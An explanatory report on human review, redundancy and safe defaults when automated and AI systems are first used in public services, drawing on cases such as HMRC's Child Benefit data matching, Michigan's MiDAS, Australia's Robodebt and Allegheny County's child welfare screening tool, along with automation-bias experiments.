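# Human review and redundancy as safeguards when AI is first used in public services

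## What are human review and redundancy, and why do they matter most at the start?

Human review and redundancy are two ways to stop a mistake in an automated system before it harms someone. In human review, a person checks what the system has decided or is about to decide. Redundancy means having more than one way to do or check the same thing, so that one failure does not reach the public. Both are much older than AI. For example, requiring a second signature on a large payment combines review and redundancy, while a hospital's backup generator provides redundancy without human review.

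Public bodies now use AI to sort claims, flag possible fraud, answer questions, read medical scans and, in a few places, renew prescriptions. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, more than double the 1,757 of the year before, and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which serves around 23 million people (National Audit Office, *DWP's approach to innovation*), is testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, has an AI-driven programme of prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment, which Cohen and Guariglia criticise in *New Records Obtained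 by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026). Portugal's government chatbot covers over 2,300 services (OECD, *AI in Government*). In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Ren, Zheng and colleagues counted 903 AI devices with US approval by August 2024, 692 of them for radiology.

Officials tend to give assurances that staff make the decisions about benefits. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP says it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say AI will not replace the people who process claims, but *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) also quotes a member of Congress who has heard from employees that the tools produce incorrect information. The value of these assurances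 therefore depends heavily on what staff can see and do.

Many of these systems are not AI in the sense of models that learn from data. OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* found long-standing rule-based systems, selective machine learning and limited generative AI across 200 government uses. Several of the best-documented failures come from fixed rules or from data matching, which compares two sets of records and flags the differences. These failures are fair evidence about the safeguards, because a claimant whose payment stops has the same problem whichever software stopped it. Faults in trained models are probably harder to find than these cases suggest, because an auditor cannot read a trained model the way they can read a rule.

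### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, uses the phrase more broadly, for any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making. The narrow sense is more useful to a claimant because it specifies when the reviewer acts. A human on the loop instead monitors a system that acts by itself, and can step in.

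If the reviewer in the loop is off sick, decisions pile up and people wait, but when nobody is on the loop to monitor the system, the wrong decisions go out along with the right ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what one could do about it. Intervention requires power, meaning the opportunity, skill and resources to stop or change the system. A monitor needs both the knowledge and the power, and someone with an off switch and a screen showing a thousand decisions an hour has very little of the knowledge.

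The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers that oversight can matter most in the moment before an output takes effect. But its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Later EDPS guidance (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter checks elsewhere.

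Some services use deferral, in which the system sends a person only the cases it is least sure of or those that carry the most risk. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* describes how the DWP does this with advance payments of Universal Credit. A machine-learning model scores each request, and an employee reviews the ones with the highest fraud risk. Deferral saves a lot of staff time, but no employee reviews the cases that the model gets wrong while rating them safe.

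### Four kinds of redundancy

The simplest kind of redundancy is duplication, such as having two officers read the same file or two servers run the same model. Duplication protects well against random problems, such as a tired officer's mistake or a server failure, but does nothing about a fault that both copies share.

A second check that uses a different method may catch errors the first one misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food aid scheme. The AI flags suspect cases for staff to correct, either on its own or alongside ordinary review, which can also find errors in cases the AI did not flag. When the share of detectable errors that the AI flags falls from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that reach the target drops from 21 to 17 with AI-only review and from 27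 to 25 with combined review. Even at 100%, the AI misses the types of error it cannot detect. These results depend on assumed rates, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact counts.

In 2024, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began looking for people who claimed Child Benefit after moving abroad. This was data matching, not AI. The Home Office compared a sample of claimants with airline passenger data and told HMRC which ones seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or longer. Passenger data record an intention to travel, so someone who cancels a trip can still appear to have left. Experienced HMRC staff therefore checked a second source, payroll tax records known as PAYE, for signs of a continuing job in the UK. That check removed 12% of the matches before anyone's payments stopped, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of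 travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The check had gaps, since PAYE does not cover the self-employed.

The last kind is a fallback, the process that takes over when the AI is unavailable or someone switches it off. Usually that means staff working by hand, so the fallback is limited by how many cases they can handle. In States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the state health department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, explains that staff could manually review only a relatively small number of food aid cases, whereas the AI can scan every one. A department in that position cannot expect the same staff to take over the AI's whole load.

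All of these are vulnerable to common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats several checks at once. For example, the checks may all rely on the same bad data.

### Why faults surface early

Early deployment is the period after a system starts affecting people and before anyone knows its faults well. Medical devices offer some of the best counts of when faults come to light, because the US regulator keeps a public record of recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices against that record and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that take the same regulatory route, 510(k), which does not require prospective testing on people.

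The 43.4% figure should be read with caution because one device can account for several recalls, and a device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time the count ended that November. A better guide is Lee and colleagues' estimate of the share of devices still free of any recall, which allows for short follow-up. It was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. So about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, roughly 1.6% a year did over the next two years, and under 0.9% a year did over the two after that, with the risk about halving each time. Some risk remains after the first year, and Ren and colleagues, who worked from much the same list of devices, found a median of about 15 months between approval and recall.

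The first months are likely to be worse partly because live data differ from test data. HMRC's pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but when the full rollout began in August 2025, the Home Office's matching went back five years. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had started because the share of claimants who matched stayed about the same.

Links between databases also break, or turn out never to have existed. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border with Ireland had a recorded departure but no recorded return, so the data matching marked them as possible emigrants. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) points out that the many outdated systems in the UK public sector make it harder to connect one service's records with another's.

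Staff also do not yet know how the system fails. Among the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' data, problems with usage were the most common (12 devices), just ahead of software problems (11) and faulty or unexpected output (10). HMRC had planned to use staff experienced in compliance work for its rollout, but they were not available in time. It brought in temporary staff instead, judged the PAYE check too complicated for them, and moved the check to the end of the process, after the payments had stopped.

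The early period starts again when the model or its data change. HMRC had run a ten-month pilot and regarded the scheme as business as usual. But the scheme had a longer data window, different staff and no upfront payroll check, so HMRC was in effect launching a new system based on the old one's results. Services could shorten the risky period by actively looking for faults, but the OECD finds that robust evaluation lags considerably behind the speed at which governments introduce AI.

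### Why public services raise the stakes

A customer who gets poor service from a bank's software can switch banks, but a family claiming Child Benefit can only deal with HMRC. A software fault also repeats in every case it fits. By October 2025 HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each. Over 8,000 of those claimants were eligible and lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. A single clerk with a mistaken idea about flights from Belfast would have harmed only the families whose claims that clerk handled.

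The people harmed are often the least able to appeal. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused by Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system, told States Newsroom that benefit claimants have the least access to legal help, and that some have no computer or cannot meet the tight deadlines for a challenge. Complaints are therefore a poor way to detect harm. HMRC pointed out to the auditors that complaints and compensation had stayed low. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in total to 51 people, under 1% of the eligible claimants whose money it had stopped. Most of those claimants may have suffered little, but HMRC also handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout, nearly one for every enquiry.

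### Wrong refusals, wrong grants and the safe default

A service can wrongly refuse or stop a benefit for someone who is entitled to it, or wrongly grant one to someone who is not. A wrongful grant costs public money, which the state can often ask for back, while a wrongful refusal immediately leaves a household without support it is entitled to.

Official measures do not always treat overpayments and wrongful refusals alike. The national SNAP payment error rate, 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, counts overpayments and underpayments. A finance expert interviewed in Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* explains that it leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away, who are measured separately. Under a new US law, most states with a rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits. A state that buys AI to lower its rate therefore has a financial reason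 to reduce overpayments but not wrongful refusals. The Beeck Center at Georgetown University sees a similar imbalance across US government AI, a significant share of which looks for fraud and noncompliance, while eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion a year in federal benefits.

A safe default is the way a case is treated until a person has reviewed it, chosen so that a mistake does the least harm. For a benefit already being paid, the safe default is to keep paying. HMRC suspended payments instead, and was encouraged by its pilot, in which 61% of the 3,656 enquiries ended with the claimant found ineligible. HMRC had also suspended payments to the other 39%, about 1,400 people, whom it did not find ineligible.

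When HMRC started again in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended any payments. This delay costs little. The National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the 23,794 cases in the first rollout were ineligible. Child Benefit for a first child is £27.05 a week, or about £117 a month, so paying those cases for an extra month at the one-child rate would have cost about £1.1 million. Larger families would raise that somewhat, but HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. A month's notice is still a weaker safeguard than paying until a person has reviewed the case, because a claimant who never opens the letter can lose the money.

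For a new prescription, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. The wrong drug can do irreversible damage, so the safe default is to hold the request until a clinician has seen it. A repeat prescription for a medicine the patient cannot safely stop taking is harder to decide, because both waiting and issuing it carry a risk.

### Two rates, and an invented agency

It takes two numbers to describe how well a reviewer works. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the check corrects. The false override rate is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the check wrongly changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a problem in signal detection, where the same two quantities go by the names of hit rate, $H$, and false-alarm rate, $FA$. Together they give a measure of how well the reviewer tells wrong from right:

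$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions has a $d'$ of about 2.6. A colleague who is just as discerning but intervenes more readily could catch 90% of errors and would then wrongly overturn about 10% of correct decisions. The colleague looks far better on catch rate alone, which is why the paper warns that a test which scores only hits "rewards suspicion".

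Real services do not always publish such rates. Michigan, for example, has not disclosed how often its AI case reader flags a case wrongly. The example here therefore uses an invented agency, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose that the agency receives 10,000 claims a month and its AI decides 5% of them wrongly. That makes 500 wrong decisions, some of them refusals and some grants, mixed in with 9,500 right ones. A reviewer checks the decisions with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 1%. The SNAP simulation also uses assumed rates. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of the real errors among its flags, so 64% end up corrected. In that simulation the AI looks for mistakes and people fix them, whereas in the invented agency the reviewer has to find mistakes that the AI made.

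## What happened when services launched automated decisions without a human check?

The reviewer at the invented agency catches 60% of wrong decisions before they take effect. Without a reviewer, the people affected have to find all the mistakes themselves. Michigan and Australia both ran benefit systems this way in the 2010s. Their software could accuse a claimant, calculate a debt and begin collecting it before staff had looked at the case. The judge in one of the Michigan lawsuits called that state's software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Both systems applied fixed rules to matched records and did not learn from data.

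### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began flagging people for unemployment benefit fraud in October 2013. The contract to build it was worth more than $47 million, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency laid off hundreds of fraud investigators around the same time.

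The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how the MiDAS software handled suspected fraud. MiDAS compared employers' records with what claimants had reported and flagged any discrepancy. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If the claimant didn't answer, the agency's rules required a finding that they had knowingly lied or hidden information, but the form did not warn them about this. MiDAS also could not distinguish lies from mistakes, and certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even when the claimant had indicated that any false information was unintentional.

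The finding usually came overnight. The claimant then owed the overpaid money plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and had the claimant's tax refunds intercepted. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff named in the case, faced a demand for an alleged overpayment of $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

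Many people did not know this was happening. The software looked back over six years of claims, and the questionnaires often went to an online account that claimants had little reason to open once their benefits had ended. People who did find out had trouble reaching anyone. According to Undark, state auditors found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered.

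One of the rules also miscalculated weekly earnings. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before an employer laid him off in February. He then claimed benefits. The agency divided his earnings by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 in each, including the weeks when he said he was out of work.

A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended this kind of averaging where better information was missing. It had also suggested that the software only recommend decisions and that an examiner review each one. Even that design would have encouraged examiners to agree with the software, because they would have needed a manager's approval to disagree. The agency, however, left out the examiner's review. In a later ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes testimony from one of the agency's lawyers,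 who had unsuccessfully advised against the fraud rules.

The agency switched off the automated fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

### Did Michigan's investigators make a difference?

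Michigan is unusually useful as evidence because some of the MiDAS cases did go to a person. By August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period, and it published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share the agency reversed | Approximate number reversed |
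|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Most accounts of MiDAS quote a higher error rate, 93%. That figure comes from a partial 2016 review of about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. If all of those are among the 40,195 computer-only cases, the agency must have reversed about three-quarters of the rest to end up at 85%. The 93% is accurate for the cases reviewed, but it overstates the error rate for all computer-only findings, and overstates the rate for MiDAS as a whole even more.

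Cases sent to an investigator had about half the error rate of those that weren't. The investigators' review may not explain this difference, because the cases weren't assigned at random and those sent to an investigator may have had better evidence from the start.

The table also leaves out accusations that investigators examined and dropped, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. The 44% therefore doesn't show what share of wrong accusations investigators caught. As a rough test, suppose that the referred cases started out as weak as the others, with 85% of the accusations wrong. To reduce that to 44% only by dropping wrong accusations, investigators would have had to drop at least 62,000 of them, about as many cases as the whole review covered. That seems unlikely, so either the referred cases were stronger to begin with or investigators found evidence that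 supported some of them, and probably both.

It was not always clear which group a case belonged in. Three months before the final figures, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put roughly 28,000 cases in the group with some staff involvement and a little over 20,000 in the computer-only group. By August the first group had shrunk and the second had nearly doubled. In the court records, the agency's witness attributed the findings against one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, to an examiner, but the log showed that the software moved each case from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8pm and 1am.

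Where people really were involved, they often repeated the software's mistakes, because they had to apply the same rules. In Michelle Davison's case, staff names appear beside every step but one. The agency sent the questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and its first notice of the decision came back undelivered. When she phoned with a new address, the agency sent a fraud finding there but never resent the questionnaire. She won a late appeal in May 2017. Staff also failed to stop averaging, in which the agency spread wages over a whole quarter. It accounted for 72% of the reversals in the May update, which covered only cases with staff involvement. This is a common-cause failure, because the investigator and the computer both relied on the same made-up weekly wage.

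Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. That is hard to reconcile with the May update. The US Department of Labor had stopped accepting averaged wages as proof, and employers often failed to supply the weekly figures that would have settled the matter, so in many of these cases nobody can be sure there was an overpayment. Still, the fraud finding multiplied Cahoo's debt by five, and the agency could not defend such findings in 70% of cases.

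The investigators probably helped, though by less than the gap between 85% and 44% suggests. It is much clearer that they were not enough, since more than two in five of the findings they had handled turned out to be wrong when the agency rechecked them.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Department of Human Services made the same averaging mistake with far more people. Its debt recovery scheme, now known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judgment, describes the method. The department took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly across the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, and raised a debt if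 they didn't give a good enough explanation.

The trouble is that Australian law sets these benefits by what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Take an invented worker who earns A\$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, which makes A\$13,000, and then loses the job. The worker claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no income. The employer's return gives only the annual total, so the averaged income is

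$$\frac{13{,}000}{26} = 500$$

dollars a fortnight, all year round. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A\$100. The department would then conclude that it had overpaid A\$200 in each of the 13 fortnights out of work. That makes a debt of A\$2,600, plus a possible 10% penalty, for someone who owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns A\$500 every fortnight. But a worker with uneven earnings can have the same annual total, so that total cannot distinguish the two, however carefully it is checked. People with steady jobs all year are also less likely to need income support, so the method was least accurate for the people the department used it on.

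### The checks that Australia dropped

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt, but it treated a discrepancy only as a reason to look more closely. According to the public inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), staff picked about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person. If that did not resolve the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records.

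Under Robodebt the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year. No team of officers could have handled that many by the old method, so claimants had to do the officers' work. They had to account for wages from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

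The department had good reason to know that most people would get an averaged debt. Anyone who did not respond would get one, and only about 40% of people got in touch during its 2015 pilots. The department did not properly evaluate the pilots, and in September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system had averaged debts.

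Automation was only part of the problem. The department also ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still used the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. When the online system later failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and the averaging continued. As in Michigan, adding staff did little good while the rule they had to follow was wrong.

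### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before Robodebt started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged that legislation would be needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

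The next warnings came from people who could see the scheme at work. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, complained that staff had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. By that Christmas, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and the main council of welfare charities had written to the minister to explain how averaging produced them. In 2017 a director at the tax office asked the department to "cease and desist" from using the tax office's data, but the department refused, according to InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022).

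An outside check also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and reported that the debts it raised were accurate, given the information available. Ministers quoted this report for years. But the Ombudsman had relied on the departments to describe their own legal advice, and they had described it falsely. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated, and it did not refer the two officials for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

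In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging income was not permissible. Nobody acted on it. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, gave much the same advice. That was about five years after the first legal warning and nearly three years after the problem was widely reported.

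### What the inquiry found, and what Australia has paid

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It made 57 recommendations, including that agencies should tell the public when they automate decisions and should let independent experts examine their business rules. It was also dismayed by the bodies that should have slowed the scheme, including the Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal.

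The Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A\$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A\$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. It promised to refund that money and cancel the debts. Some of those people may have owed something, but the government set the debts to zero instead of recalculating each one, so Australia has no figure comparable to Michigan's 85%.

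A first class action settlement in 2021 added A\$112 million. Documents uncovered through the Royal Commission led to a second, which a judge approved in June 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts it at up to A\$548.5 million, of which A\$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. Together, the settlements come to as much as A\$660.5 million on top of the refunds. Eligible people can take a fixed payment of A\$1,000 or A\$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. According to *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

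The sums in Michigan were much smaller. The agency set out to refund over \$20.8 million after its review, and in January 2024 a court approved a further \$20 million for about 3,000 people who had waited nearly nine years, according to Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

### Appeals as a late error detector

In both places, people had to prove that they did not owe money, and the agency treated silence as an admission. HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions put claimants in a similar position. This arrangement costs an agency little, but it hides the agency's mistakes because the agency cannot tell someone who is guilty from someone who has moved house or given up.

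Once a decision had gone out, an appeal was the only routine way to discover that it was wrong. In Michigan, claimants took 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period through the appeals process, and a later review reversed some 44,100 cases that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, they would have corrected only about 10% of the wrong findings, and the true share must be lower because some appeals failed.

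A low number of appeals is therefore not evidence that a system is working. The results of appeals are more informative. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed. That figure covers all kinds of cases, and people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so it is not an error rate. But it is high enough that the agency should have investigated.

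Several members of Australia's tribunal ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. Each time, the department corrected the debt in that case but went on averaging everyone else's income. This was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. An appeal fixes only one decision, so correcting the underlying rule takes someone who reads the rulings and has the authority to stop the system. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency set up a way to get important rulings to its senior officials.

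Appeals are also slow. MiDAS accused Carmelita Colvin of fraud in 2014. The accusation cost her the chance of a job with a county sheriff, and a judge did not clear her until early 2020. Most of the people who noticed the problems sooner were staff. Their complaints led Michigan to switch off the automated decisions after 22 months, before most of the people MiDAS had wrongly accused had their cases reviewed. In Australia, Taylor warned about the problems months before the online system opened, but the department went ahead.

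## Do human reviewers catch a faulty system's errors?

The staff in Michigan and Australia could do little about a bad rule, because they had to apply it. A fairer test of human review needs reviewers who are free to disagree with the software, and someone who can later work out which of its outputs were wrong. Services rarely have both, but Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, ended up with both by accident.

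### The glitch in Allegheny County

In August 2016 the county gave the call workers on its child welfare hotline a risk score. When someone phones to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which starts an investigation, or to screen it out. The score comes from two statistical models trained on the county's past cases. One predicts the chance that the authorities will remove a child from the home, and the other predicts the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool turns each prediction into a number from 1 to 20, and the call worker sees only the highest number for any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" screen-in, but a worker can still screen it out if a supervisor agrees.

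Some time after the launch, the county found that the tool's live database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look like a family with none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers saw and did. Their data ran from January 2015 to December 2017, so they could also see how decisions changed after the launch. They studied 11,802 reports, leaving out those the county must investigate by law and those about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice to make in those cases.

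The workers clearly used the tool. The county screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because it has a limited number of investigators. But among reports that scored high enough for the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers did not follow the tool blindly, though. They screened in 66% of all reports with a mandatory label, but 57% of those labelled only because of the glitch. The difference was much larger where the tool had understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their concern was justified, since when investigators followed up, they opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other families in the same band.

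De-Arteaga and colleagues think this happened mainly because the workers had other information. They had heard the call and could open the county's own records, where the family's history was intact. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. The tool gave only a number, without reasons. Reasons might have helped the workers spot the glitch, or might have persuaded them not to check the original records.

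### How much the glitch can prove

Two years later, the same researchers returned to the data in a follow-up also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They found that the glitch had not affected cases at random. Some kinds of case were more likely to get a wrong score, so workers may have treated these cases differently because the families were different, not because they recognised that the score was wrong.

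The follow-up also undermines the comparison between 66% and 57%. It uses a slightly different set of reports, and only 41 of them had a mandatory label by mistake. With so few cases, the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. The comparison is also the wrong one, because a report labelled by mistake is less risky than one that deserves the label, and workers should screen it in less often. A better test is whether workers treated mislabelled reports like equally risky reports with no label. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers seemed to screen in the mislabelled reports more often, and that the resulting investigations led to services less often than in similar cases. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that some workers deferred to the label.

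The evidence on understated risk is much stronger. Among reports that should have had the same score, the odds of a screen-in were about 1.7 times as high when the tool had shown too low a score. The odds that the investigation then led to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high. Workers evidently recognized that these families were in more trouble than even the correct score would have suggested.

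Most of the errors were small, however. Scores were off by more than five points in only about 10% of cases, so the study provides less evidence about how staff would handle badly wrong scores. Because the study used past records, the researchers also could not vary the workers' training or information to see which mattered.

Another limit is that the call workers corrected individual decisions but do not seem to have discovered the glitch. They didn't need to, because a worker who reads the file and reaches a sound decision gets the same result whether or not the score is wrong. That protects the family in the file, but the fault is still in the system when the next family's case is scored.

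### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot relies on the cockpit's alerts and stops looking for trouble. An error of commission happens when a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient doesn't need.

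On a child welfare hotline, an error of omission can leave a child in danger. In fraud detection, the errors that hurt claimants are errors of commission, in which staff accept a false accusation. The Allegheny study has strong evidence that workers avoided errors of omission but only weak evidence about errors of commission, so it is less reassuring about benefit fraud systems than it first appears.

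The International AI Safety Report (2026), an expert review of the science, finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. One example it cites is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people recruited online in the US checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves so that they could plant errors. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, which made disagreeing more work than agreeing.

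The people with the extra work corrected fewer errors, which is the result the International AI Safety Report cites. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). The extra work made them less willing to step in, but not worse at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The drop in corrections could still matter to a public service, because a missed error can do far more harm than a needless correction.

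Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Showing people three wrong suggestions at the start didn't help either, which is discouraging for early deployment, when a service might hope that a few visible mistakes would make its staff more alert. However, an online task with ten tables is a poor guide to how people behave over months in a job.

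The catch rate also depended on the type of error. People caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. On one table, the AI's suggestion was correct but seemed to break the rules, and 79% of people rejected it. Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's suggestions, so we don't know how well people would have done without them. The 31% catch rate may be due as much to the difficulty of the task as to deference to the AI.

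### Ignoring advice is different from catching bad advice

The European Commission ran a larger test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying a loan, and the professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

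Of the 1,411 people, 460 decided alone. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The remaining 477 had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

In an experiment where professionals chose between applicants rated by an AI, they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected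 by chance. EU Policy Lab's earlier note on the experiment, *Fair decision making* (2024), says that the overseers largely ignored the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

The AI's discrimination still affected people's decisions. People who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI people favoured men instead. So a reviewer can ignore most of a system's advice and still fail as a safeguard. To be useful, the reviewer has to reject bad advice more often than good advice. Even if reviewers feel independent, the measure $d'$ is zero when they reject both at the same rate.

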